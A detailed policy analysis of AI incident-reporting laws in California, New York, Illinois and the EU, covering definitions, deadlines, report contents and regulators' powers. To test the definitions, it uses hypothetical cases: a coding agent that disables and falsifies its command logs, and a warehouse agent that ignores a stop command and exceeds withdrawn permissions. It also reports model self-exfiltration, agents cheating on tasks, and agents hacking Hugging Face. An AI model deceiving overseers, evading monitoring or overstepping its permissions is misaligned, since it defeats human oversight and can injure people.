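California's legislature had taken a different approach a year before SB 53. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Newsom vetoed, required reports of any "artificial intelligence safety incident". The term meant an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways:

- a model acts autonomously in a way that no user requested;
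- someone steals, misuses or releases the weights, or the weights escape;
- technical or administrative controls fail critically;
- someone uses the model without authorisation to cause or enable a critical harm.

Critical harm meant mass casualties caused by a weapon of mass destruction. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused by an attack on critical infrastructure or by crimes a model committed largely unsupervised. Other harms of similar severity also counted. The important difference from SB 53 is that the harm did not need to have happened yet. If a model had escaped its test environment, its developer might have had to report the escape even after catching it within minutes, because the escape showed that the developer's controls did not work.

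New York's legislature adopted a similar rule in June 2025. The first version of its RAISE Act defined a safety incident as a known case of critical harm, or an incident that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" (summarised in Willkie Farr & Gallagher, 2025). Developers had to disclose each such incident affecting a frontier model (Baker McKenzie, *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*). The kinds of incident closely matched SB 1047's list, but one was broader, as any unauthorised use of a frontier model could count if it gave the required evidence. Critical harm in this version meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

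An earlier draft of SB 53 defined reportable incidents more broadly than the final act. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, gives the draft definition. It included any unauthorised access to a model's weights, whether or not anyone was harmed, and loss of control that damaged property. It also included a model deceiving its developer outside a suitable test, even without evidence that this increased catastrophic risk. The draft was narrower in one respect, because a catastrophe had to involve more than 100 casualties, compared with more than 50 in the final act.

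By 11 September, legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee's second analysis, partly by limiting some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". At the same time, they dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited the bill to models above the computing threshold. The analysis does not link the narrower incident definition to a particular objection. In a joint letter quoted in the analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected that companies might not know all the facts within the reporting period and could be fined $1 million for a paperwork error. A wider definition would have exposed companies to these problems more often. The veto of SB 1047 explains the change less well, because Newsom's published objections were mostly to that bill's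 focus on the largest models and its strict rules for ordinary uses.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, preferred California's text as a whole. She reportedly threatened to replace the New York bill with California's law or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, negotiated the compromise behind the follow-up bill, which lawmakers introduced on 6 January 2026. Legislators kept their shorter deadline but gave up their wider definition, so companies operating in both states have a single test for whether they must report an event.

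The record in both states suggests that the definitions came out of bargaining over what industry and the governors would accept. Neither the committee's analyses nor the accounts of the New York negotiations cite an estimate of how many reports the wider definitions would have produced.

### Five cases

The table below shows how the reporting rules differ for specific events. It assumes that the developer meets the size thresholds and that its model is on sale in the EU. The column for EU models also assumes that the developer has signed the Code of Practice.

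| Event | SB 53 and RAISE Act, final | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 1047, vetoed | RAISE Act, as first passed | EU, high-risk systems | EU, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the weights and nobody is hurt | No | Yes | Probably | Probably | No | Yes |
| A model passes a dangerous-capability test | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| A model deceives its developer during ordinary internal work | Only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes | Only if this raises the risk of critical harm | Only if this shows an increased risk of critical harm | No | Probably not |
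| A user's attack kills one person | No | No | Possibly, if safeguards failed | Possibly, if safeguards failed | Only if a high-risk system was involved | Yes, if the model helped lead to the death |
| AI begins to do most of the developer's research | No | No | No | No | No | No |

**Stolen weights.** The two state laws now in force or about to take effect do not cover a theft of model weights that has caused no injury. The July 2025 draft would have covered the theft without any further condition. Under SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, the developer would also have had to accept that the theft increased the risk of critical harm. It could hardly deny this for a model with serious hacking or biological skills, because the thieves could remove the safeguards. In Europe, the theft counts as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, but Article 73 does not apply because no high-risk system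 has malfunctioned or caused harm.

**A dangerous-capability test.** None of the definitions covers a pre-release test in which a model gives a novice enough guidance to produce a dangerous pathogen. Even the two broad ones required a listed kind of incident, such as a theft or a failure of controls, and no controls fail when a model answers testers' questions as asked. This gap is odd because both state legislatures wrote that incident reports would help the government if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. Officials would have to find the test result in a summary of internal-use risk, a public transparency report or, in Europe, the model report due by release.

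Suppose engineers ask a coding agent to speed up a software build. The agent switches off the program that records its commands, then writes false entries so that the record looks complete. It has deceived its developer and subverted monitoring outside a test, so whether California requires a report depends on the remaining condition, an increase in catastrophic risk. If the agent had access only to the build software, the developer could reasonably conclude that the risk had not changed much. If the agent could also reach the model weights, the same behaviour would be far more worrying, and the company should probably report it.

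SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have applied a similar risk test, but they would not have required proof of deception, because an unrequested act or a critical failure of controls was enough. The European duties depend on harm or a security breach, and a falsified log on the company's own machines is probably neither.

Suppose a man persuades a chatbot to help him design a bomb, and the bomb kills his former employer. Europe requires a report. California does not, because nobody accessed or altered the weights, the model did what its user asked, and one death falls far short of a catastrophe. SB 1047's item on unauthorised use would not have applied either, since the use had to cause or enable critical harm on a much larger scale. If the man had defeated the model's safeguards, the developer might have had to report a critical failure of controls, provided the failure made mass casualties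 more likely.

The European provider must decide whether its model led to the death, directly or indirectly. If the man could have found the same instructions in a library, the provider might argue that the model made no difference. Article 73 of the EU AI Act would apply only if the attack involved a high-risk system, and a general chatbot usually is not one.

**Automated research.** None of the definitions applies when a developer's models take over most of its research, because nothing has failed and the models are doing what the company asked. The change is also gradual, so staff would have no particular day to report as an "incident". If the developer assessed whether this work could lead to loss of control, the result would belong in its internal-use summary.

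### Whether triggers should be narrow

Supporters of narrow triggers can argue that a wide definition might cover too many events. Agents often do things that nobody requested. Arnold and Llerena cite METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, which found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. A developer that runs thousands of agents could see such behaviour every day. SB 1047 would have required a report only if the behaviour increased the risk of critical harm, but someone would still have had to assess each case. To avoid penalties for failing to report, companies might have reported almost everything, leaving a small state office to find the few serious cases.

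Requiring harm also makes the duty to report clearer, because staff can usually tell whether someone has died but can disagree indefinitely about whether a risk has increased. This applies to the three categories that require harm, although a company may still struggle to establish what caused it. The deception category does not require harm, and it is hard to apply even though it is narrow.

An initial report needs little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies, so the burden on companies matters less than it first appears. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, told legislators that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Incident reporting seems to have been less common than this. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher in a Stanford group that tracks transparency in AI, told CalMatters that only three of 13 companies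 his group had studied regularly reported incidents. A legal duty would therefore mean more work for most of them and produce more information.

Arnold and Llerena's main objection to narrow triggers is that officials will already know about most of the events that meet them. For example, the news will cover a disaster that kills more than 50 people long before a developer reports it. They also consider the deception category circular, because officials want reports to find out whether an event points to a larger danger, but a company has to report the event only if the event has already demonstrated that danger.

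The first objection needs some qualification. Officials may learn of a poisoning from the news without learning that the poisoner spent three weeks consulting a chatbot. The developer's logs may be the only evidence of this, so a report made after the harm can still give officials new information and help prevent a second attack. But it comes too late to prevent the first, and the victim must have died in a way that meets the definition, which the bomb victim did not.

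The circularity is harder to answer. California's Joint Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Newsom convened after his veto, recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users to gather as much evidence as possible. Reports of near misses would add the most evidence, because serious failures that harm no one are likely to be more common than those that do. Arnold and Llerena accept that the wider categories should carry light reporting requirements, and that legislators could keep the current narrow categories for more demanding duties.

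The case for requiring reports of only a few kinds of events is weakest for stolen model weights. A developer that discovers a theft knows it has lost control of a copy, without having to guess at the model's intentions or calculate a change in risk. Thefts should also be rare enough that reports would not overwhelm anyone. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 required developers to report a theft, but the final version requires a report only after the thieves or someone they sold the model to has hurt somebody.

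## When the clock starts and how long it runs

A developer usually has between 24 hours and 15 days to report an event that meets a law's definition, depending on the law and the harm. Some laws start the clock when the developer discovers an incident or becomes aware of it, and others when it concludes that the event is reportable. Weeks can pass between the two, so a law with a shorter period can produce a later report.

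### Deadlines in California, New York and Illinois

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES "within 15 days of discovering" it, according to the copy of the statute on CounselStack, a legal database. The act does not define discovery. On a strict reading, the 15 days start when the company learns of the event, even if it has not yet decided whether the event qualifies. A company would rather argue that it has not discovered a "critical safety incident" until it knows that the facts fit one of the four legal categories. The strict reading fits the purpose of a deadline better, because under the other a company could delay the start by delaying its legal analysis.

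If the law defines an incident by its harm, the clock can start long after the company learns of the problem, even under the stricter reading. A company may notice a theft of model weights within an hour, but the theft does not become a critical safety incident until someone is hurt.

California's 24-hour deadline instead runs from the moment a developer "discovers" that an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. The developer must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police. If a company learns of an incident on Monday but realises only on Friday that lives are in danger, the 24 hours begin on Friday.

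New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. Published descriptions differ on when that period starts, probably because the legislature changed it. In the version lawmakers passed in June 2025, the 72 hours ran from "learning of the safety incident" or from learning facts that supported a reasonable belief in one, as an older copy on CounselStack shows. The follow-up bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced that article. In the final text, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours run from "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or from "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

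The legislators joined these two starting points with "or" and did not add "whichever is earlier". The earlier date is the better reading, because otherwise a company could postpone the deadline by delaying its determination. It is also the safer date for a company to follow. The wording doesn't settle the question, because a company will normally have grounds for a reasonable belief before it makes a formal determination, so whichever date counts, the words about the other would hardly ever matter. A company's lawyers could also point out that legislators replaced "learning of" with "a determination", which suggests that they meant to give companies time to decide.

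Illinois avoided the problem by using only one starting point. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives developers 72 hours from "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred to report it to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The test is objective because it depends on whether the facts the company has would support the belief, not on whether a manager has signed a conclusion. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the duties to write a safety framework and commission audits follow a year later. The incident duty has no separate start date. New York and Illinois both adopted California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger almost word for word.

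### Deadlines in the European Union

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident "immediately" after it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. In any event, the report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer (an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital) "becomes aware of the serious incident". If someone has died, the limit is 10 days, and suspicion of a causal relationship is enough to require an immediate report.

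The limit falls to two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a widespread infringement, which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) requires the infringement to be a serious incident as well.

The draft treats an incident as causal if the harm would not have occurred in that form without it, or probably would not have. An indirect link is enough, and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan because of a flawed AI assessment. But the draft excludes harm that results from users' unexpected errors, so a provider of diagnostic software can spend days establishing whether a doctor misused the software or would have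 made the same mistake without it.

The words "in any event" make sense only if the 15 days can run out while the provider is still investigating the cause. A provider might argue that it cannot be aware of a "serious incident" until it has established that the system led to the harm, because the definition requires that link. But a provider that has established the link must already report immediately, so on that reading the 15-day limit would have no purpose.

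The draft does not define awareness. Latvijas Banka says the draft explains when a provider becomes aware, but the draft only restates the deadlines. It is also inconsistent about whose awareness counts, since one paragraph refers to the provider and another to the "provider/deployer". If the deployer's awareness counts, a hospital that notices a problem but doesn't tell the software company for a week uses up a week of the company's time to report. The draft tries to prevent this by requiring deployers to inform the provider within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

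The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of European data-protection regulators, has already defined awareness for the GDPR's 72-hour notice. It treats an organisation as aware once the organisation is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The Board allows a short investigation before that point, provided that the organisation starts it promptly. If the Commission took the same approach in its final guidance, a first alert would not start the clock, but the company would have to begin investigating it promptly.

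Weekends can extend the shortest limit, because a general 1971 EU regulation on time limits requires any period of two days or more to include at least two working days. A provider that learns of a ruined power substation on a Friday evening would therefore have until the end of Tuesday to report it.

For general-purpose models, Article 55 requires providers to report "without undue delay" and sets no number of days. The numbers come from the voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). A company that signs its safety and security chapter promises an initial report within:

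- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model's copying of itself out of secure storage;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

All four deadlines run from the moment the company becomes aware of "the involvement of their model in the incident". The company can know of an attack from the news for months without the clock starting. Once it reasonably suspects that its model played a part, it cannot wait for proof. The code allows extra time only in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define.

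Until an incident is resolved, the company updates the AI Office at least every four weeks, and it sends a final report within 60 days of resolution. An incident counts as resolved when the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The start of the 60 days therefore depends on the company's actions, but the company gains little by delaying because it must keep sending updates until then. It may cover several similar incidents in one set of reports if it meets the deadlines for the earliest.

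The Commission has also issued a reporting template for these models, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the same periods when describing the template. The only deadline for a provider that hasn't signed the code is "without undue delay", but the AI Office will probably be reluctant to accept a delay much longer than the signatories' limits.

| Law | Event | Longest time allowed | What starts the clock |
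|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Critical safety incident | 15 days | "discovering the critical safety incident" |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | "a determination" that it occurred, or facts supporting "a reasonable belief" |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Facts supporting "a reasonable belief" |
| All three states | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovering that the incident poses this risk |
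| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days, or 10 for a death, or 2 for critical infrastructure and widespread infringements | The provider or, "where applicable", the deployer "becomes aware" |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | "without undue delay" | Not specified |
| EU Code of Practice | The same, for signatories | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days by type of harm | Awareness of the model's involvement |

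### Three parts of the delay

The time between an event and the government's receipt of a report has up to three parts. The detection lag runs from the event to the developer's first sign of it, and the determination lag runs from that sign to the developer's conclusion that the event is reportable. The statutory period is the time the law allows for reporting. If it starts when the developer reaches that conclusion, the total delay can include all three parts. If it starts at the first sign, the developer has to reach its conclusion within the statutory period, and a slow analysis does not move the deadline.

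Suppose a developer supplies an AI agent that runs warehouse machinery. On 1 March the agent ignores a command to stop, and a machine breaks a worker's arm. The warehouse operator knows at once but does not complain to the developer until 4 March. By 9 March the developer's engineers have confirmed from the logs that the agent kept issuing instructions after the operator withdrew the agent's permissions. Managers and lawyers then argue about whether this counts as loss of control of a frontier model, and conclude on 18 March that it does.

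The detection lag is three days and the determination lag is 14. A 15-day clock that starts with the complaint ends on 19 March, while a 72-hour clock that starts with the conclusion ends on 21 March. The shorter clock ends later whenever the determination lag exceeds 12 days, the difference between the two periods.

| Law | Starting point in the example | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|---|
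| Illinois | Reasonable belief, 9 March | 12 March |
| New York | Reasonable belief, 9 March | 12 March |
| New York | Determination, 18 March | 21 March |
| California | Discovery of the event, 4 March | 19 March |
| California | Discovery that the event meets the definition, 18 March | 2 April |
| Article 73, if the system is high-risk | Operator's awareness, 1 March | 16 March |
| Article 73, if the system is high-risk | Developer's awareness, 4 March | 19 March |
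| Code of Practice | Awareness that the model was involved, 4 March | 19 March |

The possible dates span three weeks, and the disputed wording in California's statute accounts for two of those weeks. New York's deadline is either the earliest in the table or later than the European dates, depending on how its text is read. Had the worker died, each European limit would have been five days earlier, while the American dates would have stayed the same unless the agent still threatened someone's life. The European dates are also outer limits, because Article 73 would have required the developer to report immediately once the logs made a causal link likely on 9 March.

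None of these periods shortens the detection lag. If the warehouse operator had complained in June, almost every date in the table would have moved by three months.

### How a company can take longer without breaking the law

A company that wants more time can lengthen the determination lag. It can reserve the decision for a committee that meets every two weeks, and ask engineers to record "anomalies" without using the legal term. It can hire an outside forensic firm and wait for the final report. For the deception category of critical safety incident, it can spend weeks studying whether catastrophic risk has "materially increased". A careful company with nothing to hide might do all of these things, so an official who reads the file a year later will struggle to tell whether the company was being careful or stalling.

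These methods work best when the clock starts with a determination. They work less well in Illinois, where the company's 72 hours start once its engineers have the relevant facts, regardless of the committee's agenda. Even there, the facts must support a belief that every element of the definition is present, and the company is the first to judge whether they do. In Europe, Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code of Practice leaves open, which gives providers some leeway.

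A company can also lengthen the detection lag by monitoring less, because a developer that keeps few logs sees few first signs of an incident. Signatories of the Code of Practice promise to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and other companies to report incidents to them. The American laws require less. A large developer must describe in its published framework how it identifies critical safety incidents, but it chooses the method. Smaller frontier developers do not need a framework.

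Laws in other fields have tried to limit delays in discovering an incident and in deciding whether it must be reported. American rules on health records treat an organisation as having discovered a breach on the first day it would have known of it through reasonable diligence, so a hospital cannot postpone its deadline by failing to look. Since December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of determining that it is material, and to make that determination "without unreasonable delay after discovery". The three state AI laws contain neither safeguard.

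Regulators can also reject a company's account of when it learned of an incident. In late 2018 a researcher told Twitter about a bug that had exposed some users' protected posts. On 3 January 2019 staff at the American parent company concluded that this might be a reportable breach of personal data, but they did not tell the data protection officer until 7 January. Twitter's Irish subsidiary, which was legally responsible in Europe, notified the Irish Data Protection Commission on 8 January and argued that it had met the 72-hour limit. The Commission ruled that the subsidiary should have been aware by 3 January at the latest and fined it €450,000. Without the power to demand internal records, the Commission would have had to rely on the company's account of the dates.

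### Staged clocks in cybersecurity law

Cybersecurity law has dealt with the uncertainty of an incident's first days by requiring several reports instead of one. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, which covers energy, transport, health and other important sectors, an organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report within a month of that notification. An incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe disruption, so NIS2 covers some of the near misses that the AI Act leaves out.

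The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on products with digital components, has required manufacturers to report exploited flaws since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send a warning within 24 hours and a notification within 72 hours. According to an overview by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available, because the manufacturer cannot describe the outcome until then. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require a "light-touch notification" within 24 hours and a fuller report at 72 hours, according to the UK government's *Incident reporting*.

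The American equivalent is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Covered organisations must report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a serious incident has occurred, and within 24 hours of paying a ransom. They must also send prompt updates when substantial new information appears. These duties do not apply until the agency's final rule takes effect. The agency published a proposal in April 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final version, and moved its target to May 2026.

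The Code of Practice comes closest to this model, with an initial report, regular updates and a final report. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report followed by a complete one but does not require two steps. In the three states, a developer "may" file an amended report if it learns more. A company can file a report of a few sentences in the first days, discover a month later that the incident was far worse than it thought, and have no duty under the incident provisions to correct its report.

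Cybersecurity law also replaces part of the AI Act's timetable. Article 73 limits reporting under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental rights if the provider already has an equivalent reporting duty under other EU law and its system is on the act's list of sensitive uses. The Commission's draft applies this to AI that manages electricity, gas, water or road traffic. If such a system caused a blackout, the operator would report under NIS2, and the AI Act's two-day limit would not apply. But another passage of the draft treats an incident that the provider has already reported under NIS2 as a serious incident under the AI Act if the disruption is irreversible. The act's wording suggests a way to reconcile the two passages, because it refers to providers that are themselves subject to the other law. A software company outside NIS2 that supplies a water utility would therefore still have to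 report within two days.

### How long detection and reporting take in practice

Security breaches can go undetected for days or weeks. *M-Trends 2025* covers breaches investigated in 2024 by Mandiant, an incident-response company owned by Google. Intruders were inside a network for a median of 11 days before anyone detected them. The median was 10 days when the victim's own staff found the intruder, 26 days when an outsider such as the police told the victim, and five days when the attackers announced themselves, usually to demand a ransom. In 57% of cases the victim first heard of the intrusion from somebody else.

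IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* gives a much longer figure. The 600 organisations it studied, all of which had suffered data breaches, took an average of 181 days to identify a breach and another 60 to contain it. The gap between 11 and 181 days has at least two causes. IBM reports a mean, which a few breaches that lasted for years can raise sharply, while Mandiant reports a median. The samples also differ, because Mandiant's consists of companies that call in its investigators. By either figure, detection typically takes longer than the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow for reporting.

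The evidence on how quickly companies report a breach after discovering it is older. Redscan, a British security company, used a freedom-of-information request in 2018 to obtain about 180 breach reports that businesses had sent to the UK's data-protection regulator in the year before the GDPR applied. On average, the businesses had taken 60 days to identify a breach and another 21 days to report it. The slowest took 142 days to report after discovery. Fewer than a quarter would have met the GDPR's 72-hour limit.

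These businesses were not yet subject to that limit, so the figures don't measure how often companies miss a 72-hour deadline. Some companies have missed the deadline since. Booking.com, the travel site, learned on 13 January 2019 that criminals had obtained customers' data from hotels, and it told the Dutch regulator on 7 February, 22 days late.

An AI developer may detect some incidents faster than a retailer detects a hidden intruder, because a developer that runs its own models on its own servers should see more of what they do. But half or more of the victims in Mandiant's cases relied on outsiders for detection, and a developer will too when the harm happens at a customer's site or when thieves run a stolen model elsewhere. The determination lag may also be longer for AI, because specialists may disagree about whether an agent's deception increased catastrophic risk, while a security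 team can check whether someone copied a database.

### Early reports or accurate ones

Officials can act on an early report while an incident is still developing, even if parts of it turn out to be wrong. A warning that someone is copying a model's weights is most useful in the first hours, when investigators may still be able to trace the thieves. If one company reports a flaw in its agents, officials can alert other companies whose agents have the same flaw.

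Early reports also have drawbacks. They divert the people trying to contain the incident, and the first explanation is often wrong. They would also burden officials with false alarms, as wide triggers would. Companies worry about liability for mistakes too, which was one of industry's objections to SB 53. Illinois prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that a company made reasonably and in good faith, which should cover an honest first guess.

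Extra time alone may not make reports more accurate. In Redscan's sample, businesses took three weeks on average to write their reports, yet about nine in ten reports left out important information such as the effect of the breach. This evidence is weak, since companies without a strict duty to report may not have tried hard. Staged reporting avoids much of the choice between speed and accuracy by requiring different information at different times. The Code of Practice, for example, leaves the root-cause analysis, a study of why the model behaved as it did, for the later reports.

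The better approach depends on whether the harm is continuing. The code allows 10 days for a death but only five for a serious security breach, which makes sense because a breach may still be in progress. It is reasonable to allow 15 days for a careful report on a recruitment system that has marked down women for two years, although applicants will continue to suffer the effects in the meantime. The American laws make this distinction only through the 24-hour warning, which covers imminent death or serious injury but not a continuing theft of model weights.

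Article 73 gives providers a practical reason to report early, because they must inform the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The Commission's draft lists software updates, configuration changes and the modification of log files among these alterations.

In the American states, the report form discourages early notice. The report must include "the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident", and a company that only suspects an incident may not have those reasons yet. In the warehouse example, the developer had a reasonable belief on 9 March, but its lawyers did not agree on the reasons until 18 March. It could give provisional reasons by 12 March and amend them later, but a cautious lawyer may prefer to wait until the reasons are certain. The Code of Practice is better here because it lets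 signatories state in the report which facts they do not yet have.

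## What a report contains, who receives it and what follows

A developer can meet its deadline in California or New York with a few lines of text. The two laws ask for the same four items, as the copy of SB 53 on CounselStack and the summary of the RAISE Act by IRMI, an insurance-industry publisher, show:

- the date of the critical safety incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as one;
- "a short and plain statement" describing it;
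- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

In the warehouse example, the developer would give the date as 1 March and state that a loss of control had led to the worker's broken arm and that internal use played no part. An official who read this could log the incident, pass it to workplace inspectors or telephone the company. The form has no field for the model involved, and the official could not tell from the report how many other warehouses ran the same agent, whether the problem lay in the model or in the software around it, or whether the company had fixed the fault.

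After the Hugging Face break-in, Arnold and Llerena listed what officials would need to know to judge such an event, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long detection took, whether similar incidents had happened before and whether any harm was continuing. A company may volunteer all this in its plain statement, but neither state's form requires it.

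Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to report much more. In the first report they name the model, give the incident's dates, and describe the harm and its victims, the chain of events, and the evidence that the model was involved. They also describe their response and what they recommend the AI Office do. Later reports add the root-cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. An official could use the first report to decide whether to ask the company to restrict the model, but would still depend on the company's choice of evidence.

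For high-risk systems, the Commission has drafted a reporting template alongside its guidance on Article 73. According to *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the template has a field for other laws under which the provider has reported the same event, so officials can see which regulators already know. The follow-up probably matters more than the template. The provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault, and under the draft guidance it should answer the authorities' questions within 24 hours. The draft guidance also directs organisations that used the system, such as hospitals or employers, to report to the authority, which could give officials a second account to compare with the provider's.

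### Cal OES and the Attorney General

California's filing portal is on the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's web page, and members of the public can use it too. The centre is part of Cal OES and includes the state's technology department, military department and highway patrol, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities*. Under the state law published on CounselStack, its response team leads the state's work to detect and respond to cyber threats. That expertise suits a theft of model weights or an agent that hacks other companies, but is less useful for judging whether a model deceived its developer or how much it helped someone make a pathogen.

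The governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 included two posts and $618,000 for Cal OES to set up and run the reporting channels, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The legislature's earlier estimates left out Cal OES's costs because of late changes to SB 53. The state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, was to get eight posts and $2.2 million for its work on the act. In March 2026 the committee's staff recommended leaving both requests open.

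Two people may be enough to read the reports, since few companies have to file them. In January 2026 the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, though the number has probably grown since. Two people could not test a model themselves or check a company's logs. Cal OES has hired at least one person who knows the law well, Michael Chen, formerly of the University of Oxford, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53.

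SB 53 requires Cal OES to review every report from a developer but sets no deadline for finishing the review. Cal OES may also review reports from the public but does not have to. LawAI concludes that Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in unless a company has broken a law. It adds that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over the risks involved.

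California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can demand documents and go to court, and in 2026 he did both. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Bonta opened a formal investigation anyway, and at the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). On 16 November he sued the company under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much older than SB 53.

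*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state also alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested these claims. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026) that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to.

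If the state's account is right, even a subpoena did not get it most of the facts it wanted. A Cal OES official who has only a four-item report and wants more information would have to ask the company to provide it voluntarily or involve the Attorney General.

### New York's new office

New York's reports will go to an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office answers to the department's superintendent, according to IRMI. The department has no track record of testing AI models, but it has experience with urgent notices because it has required the financial companies it regulates to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours since 2017.

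Like Cal OES, the office must review developers' reports and may review the public's, but it can also write rules. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, these may add reporting requirements, including "post-critical safety incident information", so the office could require the details that the form leaves out. A company also needs the office's agreement to send summaries of internal-use risk less often than every three months. California does not require such agreement.

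Large developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years, or when their ownership changes, that lists their addresses and the names of owners holding 5% or more. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file the statement or to correct false information in it. The act gives the office no express power to halt a model. The office will receive its first reports in January 2027 at the earliest.

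### Powers in Europe

Article 73 is the only one of these rules that also sets a deadline for the recipient. A national market surveillance authority must take "appropriate measures" within seven days of receiving a notification. Under EU product-safety law, these can include a recall or a sales ban when a product poses a serious risk. The authority can demand the system's documentation and training data and, under stricter conditions, its source code. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must inform the bodies that protect them. The member state must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not the authority acts.

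Authorities may struggle to meet the seven-day deadline, because the first report may be incomplete and they need people who can judge it. The AI Act requires member states to give their authorities enough staff with a deep understanding of AI, but by July 2026 many governments had not told the Commission whom to contact. They have until at least December 2027 to prepare.

The AI Office is better equipped. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, though they also handle research funding and industrial policy. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to risks. For general-purpose models, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It has been able to enforce these powers with fines only since 2 August 2026. The procedure includes a hearing for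 the company, so there has hardly been time for a fine over an incident since then.

| Recipient | Staff and expertise | Duty after a report arrives | Power to demand more | Power to restrict a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Two posts proposed for 2026–27; cybersecurity centre | Review it, with no time limit | None in SB 53, but the Attorney General can issue subpoenas | None in SB 53, but the Attorney General can ask a court |
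| Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | New office inside a financial regulator | Review it, with no time limit | Can require more by regulation | None expressly |
| National market surveillance authority (EU) | Varies by country | Take appropriate measures within seven days and notify the Commission | Yes | Yes, including recall |
| AI Office (EU) | More than 125 staff in 2025, across all its work | No fixed time | Yes | Yes, including withdrawal |

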